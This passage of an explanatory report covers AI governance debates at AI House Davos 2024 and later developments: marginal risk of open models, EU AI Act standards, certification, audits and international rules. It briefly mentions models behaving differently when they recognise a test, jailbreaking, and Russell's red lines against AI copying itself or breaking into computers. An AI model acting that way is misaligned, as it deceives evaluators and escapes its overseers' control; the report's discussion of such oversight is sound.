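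A more careful way to argue about misuse is to ask about marginal risk, the harm that an open release adds to what people could already do. Peter Cihon of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was using the term at an event alongside the Bletchley summit, as Politico (2023) reported. In symbols,

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term includes everything people can do with search engines, closed models and the open models already available. Suppose 300 attempts at some kind of fraud succeed each year, and an open release would raise the number to 330. The marginal risk would be 30 frauds a year, even if criminals used the new model in all 330.

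This avoids much bad reasoning, such as blaming an open model for instructions that are in any library. It also lowers the estimated risk of releasing a model openly if closed models are easy to jailbreak, though a company with a closed model can at least ban the people it catches jailbreaking it.

However, each release changes the baseline for the next one. If ten releases in a row each add 10 per cent, the 300 frauds become about 780, though nobody has ever approved an increase of more than 10 per cent. So a regulator would have to watch the total as well. The estimates are also uncertain, and a company cannot undo the release of a dangerous model, whereas holding back a harmless one delays it by some months. This is a good reason to start with restricted access when a model has new and possibly dangerous abilities, but a poor reason to restrict models that are weaker than ones already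 available.

Tegmark said on the safety panel that this was "not a binary debate", and almost everyone agreed. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, wanted a mixture of open and closed models, and even LeCun accepted that companies would keep some models to themselves. They differed more over which models should stay closed and who should decide. LeCun did not want legislators involved. That week, Meta announced that it meant to build general intelligence and open-source it "responsibly". *The Year of Fake* (2024), a newsletter from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, pointed readers to criticism of the plan as "irresponsible".

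### The Politico debate

Politico held an Oxford-style debate in Davos that week. The audience first favoured open-source AI, then moved towards closed AI. Semafor reported this in one sentence, without giving the motion, speakers, venue or vote count, and no fuller account has turned up. The AI House Davos programme does not include the debate, so there is no reason to think it took place there.

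The result is surprising because Clegg sensed "a clear shift in favor of openness" among delegates the same week, and LeCun spoke of an emerging consensus that nobody should regulate open source out of existence. Both worked for Meta and had reason to be hopeful. The vote is also weak evidence, because the side that starts with less support has more people to win over. If 70 per cent of an audience begins in favour of open source, its defenders can gain at most 30 points, while their opponents can gain 70. Still, the debate suggests that support for openness in Davos was fairly soft, and that some people changed their minds after hearing the case against it.

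### Open models since 2024

The EU did not pass the kind of law that Ng and LeCun feared would crush open source. Under the AI Act, developers of open models do not have to write the technical documentation that other developers of general-purpose models must give regulators and business customers. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify for the exemption, they must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Llama 2's licence probably would not meet this condition.

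The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. The Act therefore gives Ng most of what he wanted for small developers, but applies the principle of those who advocated limits to the largest models.

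The threshold has become a poorer guide to which models matter. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, needed about 8 × 10²³ operations, far below the threshold. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. Yet Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum 2025 at Davos* (2025) described it as a major competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that people in Davos had hardly discussed it. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but only if it notices the model.

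Meta has become more cautious about open-sourcing its models. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. This supports Tegmark's side, since the most prominent corporate defender of openness now accepts that some models may be too risky to release. It also shows the weakness of relying on one company's strategy to provide a public good.

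The best open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the best closed ones. This supports LeCun's warning that restrictions in one country would not stop development elsewhere. It also makes limits harder to enforce, because American or European regulators cannot recall a Chinese model that people have already downloaded.

The misuse that LeCun expected has occurred as well. Attackers have used open models, as advocates of limits had warned. They have also used closed models, so keeping weights secret would not have stopped all of them. Nobody has shown how many of the attacks would have happened without open models, which we would need to know to estimate marginal risk.

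## The sessions on standards, audits and international rules

On the first evening of AI House, Andrew Ng was due to join a 45-minute panel, "AI Governance, Standardisation and Certification", with Gary Marcus, who wanted much of the regulation that Ng feared. Three of the other speakers worked on technical standards, which are written specifications that a product or process can be checked against. Sergio Mujica was secretary-general of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), Sebastian Hallensleben chaired the committee writing European standards for the EU AI Act, and Franziska Weindauer ran TÜV AI.Lab, a venture of German product-testing companies. Laure Willemin completed the panel.

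No recording or written account of it has surfaced, so it is unclear whether Ng and Marcus argued, or even whether both attended. Their views at the time are well documented elsewhere.

### Ng and Marcus on regulation

Ng told a World Economic Forum (2023) podcast a few weeks before Davos that his "biggest fear for AI" was stifling regulation. He did want rules for applications, such as requiring companies to show that their medical devices are safe and lenders to check their software for bias. But he opposed regulating the underlying technology, which he compared to electricity. Electricity can electrocute people and start fires, he said, but nobody would give up heating and refrigeration to avoid that. He came home from Davos encouraged. In *AI On the Agenda at the World Economic Forum*, he wrote that only one person had mentioned human extinction to him in many hours of conversation about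 AI and regulation.

Marcus had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful models. His main concern was misinformation, according to Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023), and he expected digital manipulation to make the 2024 election a "train wreck". That forecast was too gloomy, much like Tegmark's forecast about fakes. In May 2023 he told a US Senate hearing that AI systems needed a drug-style safety review before wide release and an agency to monitor them afterwards. He wanted every country to have such an agency or a cabinet-level post for AI, according to GZERO Media's *Regulating AI*. Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, quotes his later complaint that AI companies expect the public to absorb the harm from their products "without them paying a nickel".

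The two would probably have agreed about a biased loan system, but they disagreed about the general-purpose model underneath it. One practical argument for Ng's position is that such a model has too many uses for a reviewer to test them all. Aidan Gomez of Cohere said in Davos that regulating such a general technology across the board might be "a fool's errand".

But a small firm that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't inspect how the developer trained it, and a flaw in the model can turn up in every product that uses it. If a fraudster uses the model directly, there is no application for a regulator to examine. Ng's comparison with electricity is also awkward, because governments regulate power stations and wiring as well as toasters.

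Anna Makanju of OpenAI suggested a way to address Ng's worry about small developers. She told the World Economic Forum (2024) podcast that the burden should fall on companies able to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. With such a limit, Marcus's argument is stronger for the most capable models, and Ng's is stronger for most others. The EU AI Act combines the two approaches, with rules for sensitive applications and separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

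### How a standard gets legal force

Standards are voluntary, but under the AI Act they can matter almost as much as the law. For example, the Act treats recruitment as a "high-risk" use, so a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must train it on relevant and sufficiently representative data, check for biases that could lead to discrimination, and make it possible for a person to oversee the results. An engineer can't do much with those requirements alone, because they don't specify how many older applicants the data should include or how large a difference between men and women counts as bias.

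In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the Act's requirements into specifications. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the texts. It also looks at what international committees have already written, according to a panel announcement from CPDP, a privacy and data protection conference. National standards bodies then comment and vote. If the Commission finds that the finished standard matches the law, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal.

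A company that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. The company can ignore the standard, but has to show by its own methods that it complies, which is usually more work and riskier.

For hiring software, the company carries out this assessment itself. The Act requires an outside assessor mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed one, such as many medical devices. So a job applicant may be relying on a standard even though no independent assessor has checked that the software meets it.

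The content of the standard therefore matters a lot, and some of it is political. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, said on the same podcast as Makanju that everyone could agree AI shouldn't discriminate, but that the hard part was deciding what to test for and what should happen to a company that failed.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software shortlists 50 men and 35 women. The women's selection rate is 0.7 times the men's (0.35 / 0.50), which is below the 0.8 threshold that American regulators have long used as a warning sign of discrimination. But if the job requires a licence that only those 50 men and 35 women hold, the software would pass a test that compares equally qualified people. Whether the software is fair depends partly on why fewer women have the licence, and engineers on a standards committee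 have no special authority to decide how much that should count.

The committee's work also took much longer than planned, and the European bodies missed the Commission's deadline of the end of April 2025 for the standards. In February 2026, Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind complained that regulators had referred to standards "that do not yet exist", according to Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026). On the same panel, Etienne Chaponniere of Qualcomm said that safety standards for AI tend to come after the products because the products work without them, whereas a phone has to meet a standard before it goes on sale or it won't work with other equipment.

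The EU responded by postponing the duties. Its Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, moved the date for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies had a fair complaint that they would have to comply without the promised specifications. But job applicants will wait 16 months longer for protections the EU had already agreed, and the industry benefits from slow work in committees where its own experts are prominent.

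### What a certificate can show

A certificate is an assessor's formal statement that a system or an organisation meets a standard. A month before Davos, ISO had published its first certifiable standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. It covers an organisation's procedures, such as who is responsible for a system and how staff assess its risks, so a company can follow all of them and still release a bad model.

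Other schemes are for consumers. Nicolas Zahn led a roundtable on a "Trustworthy AI Label" just before the panel with Ng and Marcus. Switzerland already had a Digital Trust Label to help people choose digital services (Zwinggi, 2024, *How Switzerland can take the lead in responsible AI development*).

Certifying a model's behaviour is harder, for reasons close to Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant's complaint about evaluation. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to each test prompt with probability p, independently. As in LeCun's formula, the chance that a tester sees no harmful answers in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 3,000 prompts without a harmful answer, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand. This bound is useful for hiring software, whose future inputs will be job applications much like those in the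 test, but far less useful against jailbreaks, because attackers look for prompts outside the test.

With a frontier model, the tester also has to guess which abilities to look for. A test can show that a model is able to write a working computer virus, but a failed attempt is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, the tester may have prompted it badly or given it the wrong tools, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. The developer can also update the model the week after an assessor certifies it. A panel covered in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* agreed that evaluation tools were narrow and quickly went out of date.

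Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, offered a partial answer on the standards panel with Barnhart. He thought standards for a developer's process could stay the same while the specific tests changed as models improved. This seems right, but an assessor applying such standards could certify only that a developer ran certain tests, protected the model from theft and had a plan for bad results, which would not establish that the model is safe.

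### The audit roundtable

Marcus was also listed for a 45-minute roundtable on the Wednesday morning about standards and safety audits. The other participants included Kai Zenner from the European Parliament, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST, Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University and Thomas Stauner of BMW. LatticeFlow, which organised the session, said it was meant to address the safety needs of companies adopting AI.

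A short, unsigned summary on BrightTALK, a business webinar site, reports a consensus that standards and audits were essential. Participants wanted outside assessments, particularly in sensitive sectors such as finance, and wanted safety work to start early in development. The summary doesn't record who disagreed, what the audits should cover or who should pay for them.

Some participants stood to gain from that conclusion. Nine months earlier, LatticeFlow and the inspection company DEKRA had announced a service to assess clients' AI models (LatticeFlow, 2023). KPMG, an accounting firm that sells audits, also took part. Andreas Krause, whom LatticeFlow listed as a participant, was a co-founder of the company and academic chair of the ETH AI Center, one of the initiators of AI House. These interests don't make the case for outside audits wrong, since a developer assessing its own model has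 an even stronger interest in the result. But an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and a serious audit needs access to confidential information that the developer may prefer to withhold.

SB 315, signed in July 2026, made Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement goes well beyond anything recorded from the roundtable, and it gives auditors about a year to work out what a good frontier audit involves.

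Governance rules and the technical evidence needed to apply them still don't seem to be close. AI House returned to the subject in January 2026 with a panel on certification schemes, audit methods and benchmarks that included Krause and Silvio Dulinsky of ISO (RegHorizon, 2026). LatticeFlow held another roundtable that week. LatticeFlow AI's *AI House Davos 2026* describes its subject as the gap between what the rules expect and the technical evidence needed to put them into practice, a description that would also fit the 2024 session.

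### The Hiroshima and UN sessions

The Tuesday panel on the G7's Hiroshima AI Process brought Makanju together with Yoichi Iida, a Japanese official who had helped lead the process, and Amandeep Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology. The G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. In February 2025 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, opened a system through which companies publish answers to the same questions about how they follow the code. This makes their practices easier to compare, though the answers are self-reported.

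No account of what Makanju said on the panel has turned up. On the podcast, she called for a "global regime" on catastrophic risk that would include every country, and compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. She pointed out that rivals had agreed on inspections during the Cold War, and suggested that countries accepting the regime's safeguards might get computing power or tailored models in return. She said that nobody should trust companies to regulate themselves.

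The interviewer objected that the dangers of nuclear power were fairly clear, whereas those of AI were not, and Makanju agreed that the discussion had been "fairly theoretical". AI would also be harder to inspect. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and difficult to make, while anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another. Large data centres would be easier to monitor, but no agency has the power to inspect them.

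Gill had started that Tuesday at a breakfast on *Governing AI for Humanity*, an interim report by the UN's advisory body on AI. Marietje Schaake, a member of the body, was also due to speak. The advisory body recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The UN General Assembly set up both in August 2025, but neither can inspect a company or stop it from releasing an AI system.

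In a transcript published by the United Nations, a speaker warns that the countries and companies with the most computing power also have the most influence over which institutions can certify safety. By the speaker's figures, the United States held about 75 per cent of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, had no meaningful part in the main international discussions.

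The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and the UN, opened a binding treaty, the AI Convention, for signature in September 2024. By January 2026, close to twenty states and the EU had signed it (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention mainly concerns human rights and democracy, and leaves each country considerable freedom over how to deal with private companies.

### Two Swiss launches

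The Swiss foreign ministry used AI House to launch two projects. One was a pilot network for red-teaming, in which researchers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The ministry ran it with the ETH AI Center, and Florian Tramèr of ETH and Carmela Troncoso of EPFL shared the academic lead. Companies would describe how they used AI and what they feared, and the researchers would try to break the systems. Members of the network would see the results first so they could prepare fixes before publication. All the findings would go into a database of attacks and defences.

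The plan addressed a real problem. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* records a researcher's complaint that it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw in a model that many other companies build on. But the membership was an odd mix. Microsoft (2024) announced "12 major tech companies", among them an insurer and the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The list included Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Cohere, but not OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. It is unclear what the network later produced.

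The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) is better documented. Alexandre Fasel, Switzerland's state secretary for foreign affairs, argued that private companies had most of the capacity to develop generative AI and might neglect products that people in poorer countries needed and could afford. ETH Zurich (2024) explained that researchers would apply for computing power and expertise they could not otherwise get, and would have to publish their results. The founders included Data Science Africa and two supercomputing centres, one Swiss and one Finnish.

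Pilot projects began in 2024, including better weather prediction for African farmers and a smartphone tool for spotting plant disease early, according to CSC's *The International Computation and AI Network*. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) mentions a partnership with AI Singapore to adapt a Swiss language model for Southeast Asia. The network was still operating in July 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026). It seems to be the most durable result of the 2024 governance sessions, though it is more about access to AI than control of it.

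### Russell's red lines

Stuart Russell's roundtable with Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who used to run the WEF's AI work, was billed as a "pragmatic discussion" of how to create red lines and put them into practice. Nothing from it is on record, but Russell had explained the idea to a US Senate committee six months earlier. He wanted regulators to take an AI system off the market if it crossed certain lines, for example by copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. Developers would have to show in advance that their systems would not do these things.

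The lines are attractive because most people can agree on them even if they disagree about AGI. The burden of proof is harder to accept. Nobody can currently prove how an LLM will behave with every possible input, so a strict version of the rule would keep all the leading models off the market. Russell answers that this is the developer's problem, as it would be for a company that could not show its aircraft was safe. A weaker version, with penalties after a breach, would be much easier to enforce, but the penalties would come too late to prevent the worst harms.

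The EU has banned some uses of AI, including social scoring, since February 2025. These bans mostly concern what people do with AI, whereas Russell was thinking of what a system does by itself. In September 2025 he was among more than 200 signatories of an appeal for governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Governments had not done so by early December.

Russell's other risk session, "AI in Peace and Conflict", took place on the Monday and included two speakers from the International Committee of the Red Cross. He had campaigned for years against weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In October 2023 the Red Cross committee's president and the UN Secretary-General jointly called for a treaty on such weapons by 2026. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments meeting in Geneva agreed only to start developing rules, according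 to the Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, so a treaty that restrains either country looks unlikely soon.
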